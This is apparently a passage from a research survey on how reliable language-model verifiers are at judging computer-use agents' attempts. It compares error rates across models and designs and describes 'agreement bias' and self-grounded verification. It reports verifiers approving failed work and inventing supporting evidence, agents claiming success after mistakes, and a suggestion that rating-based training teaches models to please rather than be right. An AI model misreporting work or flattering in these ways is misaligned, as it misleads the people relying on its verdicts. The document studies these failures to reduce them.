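Narrower questions can produce much more reliable labels. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent must complete in order. For every step, an annotator recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer then labelled the same steps without first seeing the annotator's answers. Neither was allowed to use a language model. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for identifying the subgoal.

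Reaching this reliability took more than 5,000 hours of work across the whole set. Annotators spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task.

Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The table shows results for the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting. The first four rows are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and give "yes" and "no" answers equal weight, even when one is rare. The last row is the share of subgoals for which the final status was right.

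| Question | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Was the subgoal complete in the end? | 95.6% | 94.1% |

The step labels show that this judge often fails to recognise an impossible subgoal. People considered the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in only 5.1%. A judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46 on that question, so this judge's 61.9 is closer to no skill than to the human score. A test of final results alone would have missed this and made the judge look almost as good as a person. The weakness matters most when a verifier must decide whether a failure was the agent's fault, or when it advises an agent during a task.

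The 94.1% in the last row also overstates how accurate the judge would be on whole tasks, because it is measured per subgoal. OSWorld-Pro counts a task as complete only if the agent finished every feasible subgoal, and tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would judge every subgoal correctly in only about 57% of tasks, compared with about 66% for the human reviewer. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the real figures are likely to be higher.

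### Obvious failures and near misses

A verifier's false positive rate depends heavily on which failures are in the test. Some failures are obvious, such as when an agent clicks the same dead button until it runs out of steps. Others look like successes except for one wrong detail.

Many of the failures in AgentRewardBench are obvious. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 trajectories in which the agent ran out of steps, and the annotators had labelled 663 of these (94%) as failures. Those 663 make up 70% of the 946 failures in the set, so a verifier can reject most failures just by checking whether the agent finished.

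A single FPR for all failures can hide a large difference between easy and hard ones. In a rough calculation that assumes the test tasks had the same mix as the whole set, the precision and recall of the best GPT-4o judge imply an FPR of about 14%. If that judge rejected every failed attempt that ran out of steps, all its false positives would come from the 283 failures in which the agent stopped by itself, and its FPR on those would be about 45%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the judge may also have passed a few unfinished attempts.

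Weak agents make a test easier for the same reason. They fail often and in obvious ways, so a verifier tested on their attempts may do much worse on a better agent, whose remaining failures are more subtle. This may partly explain why the benchmark verifiers in the previous section had a higher FPR for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B. Weak agents also inflate plain accuracy. On AgentRewardBench, a verifier that rejected every attempt would be about 73% accurate.

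A direct way to test the hard cases is to construct them. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the final result of desktop attempts that people had confirmed as successful. The near misses contained a small error that broke the task, such as a file saved under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. The harmless variants differed only in things that did not matter, such as window size or the number of open tabs. Their verifier, which is similar in design to WebJudge, accepted 12% of the near misses and 94% of the harmless variants.

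The test needs both near misses and harmless variants. A verifier that rejected anything unusual would do well on the near misses and badly on the harmless variants, while a lenient one would do the reverse. Nobody needs to label the variants from scratch, because the change the researchers made determines the correct verdict.

The same verifier wrongly passed ordinary failures less often than near misses. Xie and colleagues used it to score agents on their benchmark, and at the hardest level it passed 4% of the o4-mini agent's attempts, or two of 50 tasks. Even if both passes were mistakes, its FPR on these attempts was only about 4%, a third of its rate on the near misses. The size of the gap is uncertain because the sample is small and the main text doesn't give the number of near misses.

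A good test set needs real failures as well as constructed near misses. Researchers construct near misses by taking attempts in which the agent did everything right and adding mistakes they thought of, such as wrong file names. Real agents also misread a page, build on the mistake for many steps and then report success. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed attempts by six agents back to their causes and found a median delay of 17 steps between the mistake and the first clear sign of it.

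### Too few failures, or the wrong agents

A very low FPR often reflects a small test. If a verifier passes none of 60 failures, its true FPR could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out an FPR above 1% would require it to pass none of about 300 failures. Results for one part of a larger benchmark can rest on even fewer cases. One judge in AgentRewardBench had a precision of 87.5% on AssistantBench, which could come from 7 correct approvals out of 8.

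The verifier's own randomness adds to the uncertainty. Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier repeatedly with identical instructions on the same 140 attempts, and its kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck, and should measure the final version again on attempts not used to choose it.

Finally, test results for one type of agent may not apply to another. An agent that types commands into a terminal can complete a task while producing few or no screenshots, which leaves a verifier that relies on screenshots with little evidence of success. On MyPCBench, a set of tasks on a simulated personal computer, the official success rate for GPT-5.5 was 45.1%. When Hu and colleagues gave their judge the terminal output and tool-call responses along with the screenshots, the rate was 85.0%. Part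 of the increase comes from their more generous measure, which counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. But a verifier limited to screenshots could still reject a lot of valid work by such an agent, and a test set of only agents that click and type in a graphical interface would not reveal the problem.

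## Does a stronger model make a better verifier?

A verifier usually becomes stricter when it uses a newer, more capable model. It passes fewer failed attempts but often rejects more successful ones. In several published tests, an older or smaller model matched human judgments better than a newer or larger one.

### What "strong" can mean

In the phone case example, a developer whose verifier approved the $6.99 case might look for a stronger model to run it on. "Strong" could mean that the model can solve the task itself, which here is finding the cheapest opaque case in the shop. Most public leaderboards measure this ability. It could also mean that the model reads screens and long records well enough to detect that none of 60 screenshots shows a list sorted by price. Or it could mean that the model has low error rates as a verifier when compared with human labels, or that it is more capable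 than the agent whose work it checks.

The developer needs a model that verifies accurately, and its other abilities matter only as far as they predict that accuracy. They don't predict it perfectly, since a model that does shopping tasks well can still mark good attempts as failures over trivial flaws. During development, the Universal Verifier rejected attempts over points such as an unsupported remark that students can take most Coursera courses for free, so its designer had to add a general rule to separate minor flaws from critical ones.

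### A new model in an old verifier

The most direct test is to change the backbone and leave everything else alone. Rosset and colleagues did this with the WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge, replacing their original models with GPT-5.2 but keeping the instructions and the method of selecting screenshots. They compared the outcome verdicts with human labels on both of their datasets:

| Verifier and backbone | FPR, 140 WebTailBench attempts | FNR | Kappa | FPR, 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts | FNR | Kappa |
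|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

In all four comparisons, the false positive rate fell and the false negative rate rose. The WebVoyager evaluator improved overall on both datasets, but WebJudge got worse on the first, where it rejected more than half of the successful attempts after the change.

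Whether that makes WebJudge a worse verifier depends on its use. About 58% of the attempts in the first dataset succeeded. WebJudge would report a success rate of about 48% with o4-mini and only about 28% with GPT-5.2, so the newer model makes the benchmark score much less accurate. But if a developer used WebJudge to select training data from an agent that succeeds on 20% of its tasks, the newer model would give cleaner data, despite its lower kappa. At the same error rates, switching from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 would raise the share of selected attempts that really succeeded from about 43% to about 61%.

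### How much comes from the design?

Rosset and colleagues conclude from these results that the Universal Verifier's advantage is "architectural rather than model-driven". A newer model did not bring the older designs up to its level, which supports them. The opposite test is to run the new design on an old model. They published that result too, in an experiment in which each of seven OpenAI models ran the Universal Verifier by itself, writing the rubrics and scoring the attempts. Combining the two experiments gives a fuller comparison on the 140 WebTailBench attempts:

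| | With GPT-4o | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager evaluator | FPR 0.45, FNR 0.24, kappa 0.31 | FPR 0.10, FNR 0.44, kappa 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier | FPR 0.36, FNR 0.12, kappa 0.53 | FPR 0.00, FNR 0.28, kappa 0.68 |

(The kappa of 0.68 comes from this experiment. The 0.64 in the previous table is an average over three other runs.)

Switching from the old design to the new one raises kappa by 0.22 with GPT-4o and by 0.25 with GPT-5.2. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raises it by 0.12 in the old design and by 0.15 in the new one. So the design makes more difference, but the model also matters a good deal.

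The model matters more than the verifier's design for reducing false positives. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the old design's FPR from 0.45 to 0.10, while the new design with GPT-4o still had an FPR of 0.36. The near-zero FPR that Rosset and colleagues emphasise therefore depends heavily on the model. The new design did more to prevent the verifier from rejecting good work, lowering the FNR from 0.24 to 0.12 with GPT-4o and from 0.44 to 0.28 with GPT-5.2.

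This comparison probably overstates the new design's advantage. Its developers refined it on these same 140 attempts, whereas the older verifiers kept instructions written for earlier models. With a few added lines telling it to overlook minor flaws, GPT-5.2 might have accepted some of the successes it rejected. On the 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts, which the developers did not use for refinement, changing the model alone closed about half of the kappa gap between the WebVoyager evaluator and the Universal Verifier.

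Rosset and colleagues also separated the writing of the rubric from the scoring. GPT-5.2 wrote every rubric, and only the scoring model changed:

| Scoring model | FPR | FNR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

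GPT-4o is clearly the weakest scorer. Results don't trend upward from o3 onward, and GPT-5.4, the newest model, is slightly behind o3. The differences among these later models are too small to support a ranking because they are no larger than the run-to-run variation described earlier, from 0.64 to 0.71. The dataset has only about 59 failures, so an FPR of 0.07 means four wrongly passed attempts and an FPR of 0.03 means two.

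The models differ in how strict they are. According to the published rates, GPT-5.1 passed about 7 failures and rejected about 11 successes, while GPT-5.2 passed no failures and rejected about 23 successes. The choice between them depends mostly on whether a team would rather pass some failures or reject more successes.

Rubric quality made little difference to GPT-4o, whose kappa was 0.53 with its own rubrics and 0.54 with GPT-5.2's. For o4-mini, the better rubrics coincided with a rise in kappa from 0.59 to 0.66 and a drop in FPR from 0.15 to 0.07. If this improvement holds up, it would require little extra compute, since the verifier writes one rubric per task and can reuse it for every attempt.

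In a verifier with several parts, a larger model also helps some parts more than others. *OS-Themis* (2026) describes a verifier for agents that use graphical interfaces, with four components named Selector, Verifier, Reviewer and Judge. All four normally ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. The developers then replaced one at a time with Qwen3-VL-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters:

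| Component on the larger model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.4% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
| Selector | 80.6% | 86.1% | 72.7% |
| Reviewer | 79.3% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Judge | 82.4% | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Verifier | 82.5% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

No single replacement raised accuracy by more than about 3 points. The larger Reviewer made the system stricter but not more accurate overall, much as GPT-5.2 did in WebJudge. The larger Judge made the system more lenient, so it accepted many more of the successes with slightly lower precision. A larger model therefore does not always make a verifier stricter, and its effect can depend on the role it plays in the system.

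### Newer, larger and slower models

Tests with models from several developers also show no consistent benefit from size or recency. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared several judges with human labels on 128 attempts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, reached a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.6 itself. GPT-5.4 did badly because it rejected too many attempts. When Ma and colleagues chose a judge for MM-ToolSandBox, the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with their experts better than GPT-5.4 did. Each test used little more than 100 attempts, so chance could explain a gap between any two judges. The tests still show that a team can't safely pick a verifier by its rank on a general leaderboard.

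Letting a model reason for longer is another way to make it stronger, with similarly uneven results. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tests judges that can use tools to inspect an environment, GPT-5-mini generally judged better at medium reasoning effort than at low, but high effort was not consistently better than medium. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged worse with its reasoning mode on than off.

### Reading a long record

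A model may know what a task requires and still miss the one screenshot that shows the mistake. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can catch such mistakes, using recordings of people working on desktop computers. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Pairing each recording with the other instruction produces a failed attempt that looks finished. For example, one instruction asked for a logo with a triangular accent, but the recording paired with it showed someone drawing a pentagon instead, then colouring and exporting the logo correctly. Half of all recordings in the benchmark have more than 120 steps.

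The researchers sent each record, with up to 300 screenshots, to the judge in a single request. The table shows results on the 528 hardest items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Judge | Successes passed | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
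| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.2% | 49.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.9% | 47.2% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% |

An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters beat GPT-5.5 by 9 points, and a 9-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 rejected far more of the failures than either model, but it also rejected almost half of the successes.

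Part of the gap may come from how the researchers prepared the images. They merged screenshots into grids of four for the two Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 could use software tools to choose which screenshots and actions to open, its balanced accuracy rose to 80.9%, the best in the study. So it probably scored low in the single-request test more because it had trouble finding the evidence than because it had trouble understanding the tasks, although the change of software altered several things at once. Qwen 3.6 27B's balanced accuracy fell to 70.4% with tools.

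The test covers only near misses that people recorded, so it can't show how well these judges reject the more obvious failures of real agents.

Some models can't take in a long record in one request. When Wang and colleagues tried to send all the screenshots from an OSWorld-Pro attempt at once, which could mean hundreds of images and 500 megabytes, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open-weight models returned errors about request size, image count or context length. A verifier using one of those models would have to omit screenshots or split the record, so its accuracy would depend partly on how well the surrounding software selected what to send.

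### The newest models

There is much less evidence on models released since mid-2026. In the OSWorld-Pro results described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched a human reviewer at judging whether a subgoal was complete but did much worse at recognising impossible subgoals.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (October 2026) includes judgements by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but on a different question. For each of 30 failed attempts and 10 decoys, the models had to identify the step where the agent made its mistake or answer that there was none. They came within three steps of each other on only 10 of the 40, including 8 where they gave the same answer. If each attempt has a single right answer, at least one of the two models was far from it on the other 30.

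Claude Opus 5.5 found no mistake in more than a third of the failed attempts and flagged none of the decoys, while the GPT-6 judges tended to report mistakes more often in both. Of the 30 failures, a human annotator found no mistake in 7 and agreed exactly with Claude Opus 5.5 on 15, more than with any other judge. But one person's labels on 30 attempts can't establish which model is more accurate. Finding the mistake is also harder than deciding whether the task succeeded, so these models may agree much more when verifying outcomes. Still, they disagreed so much here that there is little reason to assume two leading models are interchangeable as judges.

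### When the ability to solve a task helps

A verifier may not need to be good at the task itself, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking proposed factors takes one multiplication. The advantage is less clear in the phone case example, where the verifier doesn't have to navigate the shop but can confirm that a case is the cheapest only if the record shows enough of the other prices.

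In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's ability to solve a problem helps it check another model's answer. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. All were text problems with known answers, and none involved screens or actions. Fourteen open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each served as both *generator*, the model that answers, and verifier.

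The researchers sampled 64 answers from each model to each problem. The share of correct answers is the model's pass rate p_G(x) on that problem, and the average pass rate over all problems measures how well the model solves them. The difficulty score d(x) of a problem is the average pass rate of all the models on it, so a high score means an easy problem. Each verifier judged samples of eight answers from each generator, half of them correct where possible. Without seeing the reference answer, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

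This design let the researchers vary the problem, the generator and the verifier separately.

Problem difficulty mainly affected false negatives, where a verifier rejects a correct answer. Verifiers accepted correct answers more reliably on easy problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent relationship with difficulty. This is because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and their own solution is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false negatives contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

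**The strength of the generator** mainly affected the verifier's false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepted. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics answers, its FPR was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so harder questions alone don't explain the difference. Weak models tended to make visible mistakes such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it to a wrong but convincing answer.

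Stronger verifiers were more accurate overall, but the benefit varied with the difficulty of the problems. On medium-difficulty problems, accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve them, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. On hard natural-language reasoning problems, verifiers did worse than chance, and better problem-solvers were no better at checking. On easy problems, accuracy rose sharply only among verifiers that could solve about 90% of them.

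Zhou and colleagues also compared a strong verifier, GPT-4o, with a much weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, as filters for mathematics answers. They measured how much the share of correct answers rose after the verifier discarded those it judged wrong. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard problems and with strong generators. Neither verifier helped much in these cases, and with strong generators the gain was at most about 10 percentage points.

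Most of these models are now old, and verifying computer work is a different job. The verifier can often check the agent's claims against screenshots instead of solving the task again, but the screenshots may leave out what it needs. Still, the web benchmarks' verifiers had a higher FPR for GPT-5 than for Fara-7B, which fits the result about strong generators. A developer who upgrades the agent therefore needs to measure the verifier's error rates again.

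### A weaker verifier can help a stronger agent

A verifier can be useful without being more capable than the agent. In April 2026, Kwok, Li and colleagues reported using Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and more expensive model, at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Submitting the chosen attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%.

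The July paper *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The success rate was 83.1% for a single attempt and 86.5% when Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts. At least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of the tasks, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the improvement possible with a perfect verifier. These percentages are consistent with a benchmark of 89 tasks, where a gain of 3.4 points is about three tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The method also raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 on simulated medical records from 70.2% to 73.3%.

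Choosing among attempts is easier than certifying one. Suppose there are two attempts at each task. If both succeed or both fail, the choice makes no difference. The verifier matters only when exactly one succeeds, and then it needs to prefer that one. If it does so with probability q, its gain over choosing at random is

gain = P(exactly one succeeds) × (q − ½)

Any verifier that ranks the attempts better than a coin toss improves the result. Kwok and colleagues measured q at about 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench. General leniency does no harm here, because it raises both scores. A verifier that gives a failed attempt 15 out of 20 and a successful one 17 still chooses correctly. If it had to certify each attempt separately with a pass mark of 10, it would pass both.

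In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, the agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and returned the same results. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the other, it never made this comparison on the real database, and its solution was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the difference but described the better attempt in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". When it had to score each attempt with a whole number from 1 to 5, it gave both the same score in 88 of 100 trials.

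Kwok and colleagues recovered a preference by averaging all the scores the model could give, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score. With a 20-step scale, the average favoured the correct attempt in 77 of 100 trials. In those trials, the model assigned slightly more probability to low scores for the failed attempt, which was enough to choose between the two but would not have been enough to reject the failed one outright.

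Agents can also gain a lot on desktop tasks when a verifier compares their attempts. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a judge that turns each attempt into a short account of what the agent did and compares the accounts. On OSWorld, the judge raised the success rate from 62.6% to 69.9% for an agent on GPT-5 and from 49.8% to 60.2% for one on the smaller GPT-5 Mini. The weaker agent gained more, as in Zhou and colleagues' text experiments, though it also had more room to improve.

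These results don't show that Gemini 2.5 Flash can reliably judge whether a single attempt succeeded. On about 8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, all five of GPT-5.5's attempts failed, and the method still submitted one of them. A benchmark counts that as a failed task, but a user who has asked an agent to buy something needs to know if the purchase did not go through. The verifier must therefore be able to reject every attempt.

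## Why do strong verifiers pass failed work, and what reduces it?

A verifier may approve a failed attempt even though its model can correctly describe what the task required when asked separately. Andrade and colleagues, who first reported this pattern in July 2025, call it *agreement bias*, a tendency to approve what the agent did. They found less of it in stronger models, but some in every model they tested. The bias shrinks when the model describes what success looks like before it sees the attempt. Checking each requirement against selected screenshots also seems to help. However, both methods can make a verifier reject good work.

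### Approving a failure and explaining why

In one test case, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant in a certain category that had the word "killer" on its packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer", put the first result in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The verifier passed the attempt and wrote that the agent had added the cheapest matching deodorant to the cart.

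In a similar case with a red blanket, the verifier wrote that the agent's claim to have found the cheapest blanket was misleading because the agent had not compared prices. It still passed the attempt, on the grounds that there was a red blanket in the cart.

Another agent had to give the location of an item on a page of classified ads. It answered in its first step, before opening the item. The verifier approved the answer, citing details from a product page the agent had never visited. The answer happened to be right, so the benchmark's script also passed it, but the record gave the verifier no evidence for it.

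To measure how common such approvals are, Andrade and colleagues collected about 1,300 attempts at tasks from VisualWebArena and OSWorld. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash made the VisualWebArena attempts and succeeded on 47% of them. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, made the OSWorld attempts and succeeded on 22%. Each verifier received all the screenshots and actions and chose between success, partial success and failure, with only success counting as a pass. The correct verdicts came from the benchmarks' scripts, after the repairs to VisualWebArena described earlier. The repaired scripts agreed with human labels 98% of the time on a separate set of attempts.

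GPT-4.1 Mini detected 40% of the failed attempts, GPT-4.1 64% and GPT-5 78%, so even GPT-5 passed more than a fifth of them.

Recall, the share of successes that a verifier passes, doesn't measure how often it passes failures. GPT-4.1 Mini had a recall of 96% and GPT-5 only 86%, so a team that compared recall alone would pick the worse verifier. Accuracy can also be misleading. On OSWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 97% and an accuracy of 71%, but it passed 37% of the failures. Because most attempts had failed, more than half of the attempts it passed were failures.

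The bias was strongest on short attempts, where a failure can look just like an efficient success. Averaged over three models, the verifiers detected 41% of failures among OSWorld attempts of up to 10 steps and 89% among those of more than 30. Only 2% of these long attempts succeeded, and in many the agent was visibly lost, for example opening one irrelevant application after another.

### Why this is not self-preference

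Agreement bias is separate from a model's preference for its own writing, though that preference would also make a model approve too much of its own work. Agreement bias appears even when the agent runs on an unrelated model. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 both passed many failures by the Gemini and UI-TARS agents. The verifiers also received the agents' actions in a standard format, without the reasoning, so the input contained little text that could have triggered such a preference.

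Andrade and colleagues also varied the agent while keeping the tasks the same:

| Verifier | Agent's model | Agent's success rate | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 28% |

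Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the same share of failures for an OpenAI agent as for a Google agent of similar ability. It detected a smaller share for the agent that shared its own model, which was also the strongest agent. Strong agents failing in more convincing ways is a more likely explanation than self-preference, because Gemini 2.0 Flash's detection rate fell just as much on that agent. Using a verifier from another developer may help against other biases, but this evidence gives no reason to expect it to fix agreement bias.

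### Common remedies that help little

The model seems to have the relevant knowledge. When asked how people usually buy the cheapest deodorant of a certain kind, it mentioned sorting the results by price, checking the packaging and going through checkout. But it did not apply these points when it judged the attempt.

Andrade and colleagues suggest two causes, both in how developers train these models. A model may store a fact in a way that makes it hard to retrieve in some contexts, and training on human ratings may teach it to please people rather than to be right. They did not test either explanation, which would have meant retraining large models. But they did test several common ways to improve a verifier. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena:

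| Change to the verifier | Failures detected | Successes passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 90% |
| Only "success" or "failure" as possible verdicts | 36% | 90% |
| Access to web search | 44% | 92% |
| Detailed instructions for each type of web task | 53% | 83% |
| Longer reasoning before the verdict | 55% | 90% |
| Stating the requirements in a separate first step | 71% | 84% |

Removing the "partial success" option made the bias worse, probably because the model had used it for attempts that looked good but incomplete. Web search did not help, which fits the view that missing knowledge is not the problem. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts changed almost nothing.

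The researchers also asked the model for a confidence score for each attempt and adjusted the scores using 605 attempts with known results. This raised the share of detected failures from 37% to only 40%. The model had given about three quarters of all attempts a score in the top tenth of the scale, and no adjustment can separate successes from failures that have the same score.

### Stating the requirements before seeing the attempt

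The last row of the table is the method that Andrade and colleagues propose, which they call *self-grounded verification*. It uses two separate requests to the same model. In the first, the model receives the task g and the opening screenshot s₀ and writes a description k of how people usually complete such a task. In the second, it receives the task, the whole trajectory τ and its own description, and gives a verdict:

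k ~ P(· | g, s₀), then verdict ~ P(· | g, τ, k)

In the deodorant case, the second step now detected that the agent had neither sorted the results by price nor checked the packaging. The verdict changed to partial success, which counts as a failure.

The model has to describe the task and judge the attempt in separate requests, because a model that can already see the attempt tends to describe the task in a way that fits what the agent did. When it did both in one request, with the whole attempt included, it detected 49% of failures, barely more than the ordinary verifier. Splitting nearly the same instructions into two requests raised this to 67%, and writing instructions specifically for the first step raised it to 71%.

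The method improved failure detection in all 14 model configurations tested. The table shows results for seven of them, with both benchmarks combined. The last column is the gap between the success rate the verifier reports and the true rate.

| Verifier model | Failures detected | Successes passed | Success rate overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% | 41 → 29 points |
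| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 37 → 17 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% → 70% | 93% → 89% | 28 → 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 27 → 12 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% | 19 → 10 points |
| o4-mini | 71% → 82% | 88% → 86% | 11 → 6 points |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 8 → 2 points |

A verifier can detect more failures just by rejecting more attempts, so the increase in detected failures matters only if it is larger than the increase in rejected successes. GPT-4.1 Mini detected 25 percentage points more of the failures and rejected only 4 points more of the successes. GPT-5 detected 9 points more of the failures and rejected 1 point more of the successes. The confidence scores also separated successes from failures better. On VisualWebArena with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probability that a random success scored higher than a random failure rose from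 65% to 74%.

The method also raised precision measured against human labels. On the VisualWebArena part of AgentRewardBench, precision rose from 73% to 80% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 80% to 86% with o4-mini.

Some of the additional rejections are debatable. One agent had to buy the cheapest canvas print with grapes. It searched and bought the first matching result without sorting by price. The script passed the attempt because the agent had bought the right print, but the two-step verifier failed it because nothing in the record showed that the print was the cheapest. The script's verdict is more useful for a benchmark score, since the user got what they asked for, but the stricter verdict may be better for training data, because an agent trained on this attempt will learn to buy the first match.

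The method doesn't improve a model's visual perception. In one failure that the verifier still passed, both it and the agent had miscounted the objects in a picture. A description of how to do the task can include a step for counting them, but can't ensure that the verifier counts correctly.

### Effects on an agent that follows the verdict

An agent that receives feedback during its work gets little from a verifier that approves almost everything. On VisualWebArena, Andrade and colleagues had a verifier check the work each time the agent declared itself finished. The agent succeeded on 45% of the tasks alone, 46% with the ordinary verifier and 54% with the two-step one. On OSWorld, where the verifier checked every five steps, the rates were 22%, 24% and 27%. (An appendix to the same paper gives smaller gains for the two-step verifier, about 5 and 2 points, without explaining the difference.)

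The ordinary verifier approved flawed work on about 30% of the VisualWebArena tasks, so the agent had no reason to continue. The two-step verifier turned about 10% of the tasks from failures into successes. It also rejected correct work on 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent still succeeded on most of these (6.6% of all tasks), and a success turned into a failure on only 0.8%.

In one of the harmless cases, an agent gave the right answer about a listing without searching for the item first. The verifier sent it back to search, then again to open the listing, and the agent gave the same correct answer all three times. In a harmful case, the request allowed either Ohio or Pennsylvania. The agent's first result was acceptable, but the verifier required the cheapest option across both states. The agent couldn't return to the Ohio results and ran out of steps.

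A false rejection does little harm here because the agent can try again, which mostly just takes more computation. An agent with the two-step verifier used 2.2 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary verifier. When a verifier scores a benchmark or selects training data, the agent cannot try again after a false rejection.

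The pattern was similar when the agent retried each failed task from the start, with notes on what had gone wrong. Over three rounds, verdicts from the benchmark's script raised the success rate by up to 21 points, and the two-step verifier by up to 10. With the ordinary verifier, progress soon stopped because the agent had nothing to correct once its failed work had been wrongly passed.

### Finding the right screenshots

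A verifier that states the requirements first still has to find the evidence for each one. The WebVoyager evaluator leaves this to the model, which receives up to 30 screenshots at once and no list of actions. Xue and colleagues, who built Online-Mind2Web, object that so many images can overload the model, while a verifier that sees only the last screenshot misses everything before it. Their own verifier, WebJudge, works in three steps:

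1. The model reads the task and lists its key points. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that reach a set threshold.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides between success and failure.

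WebJudge agreed with human judgement on about 85% of attempts by six web agents, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager evaluator. WebJudge's success rates were off by 3.8 points on average.

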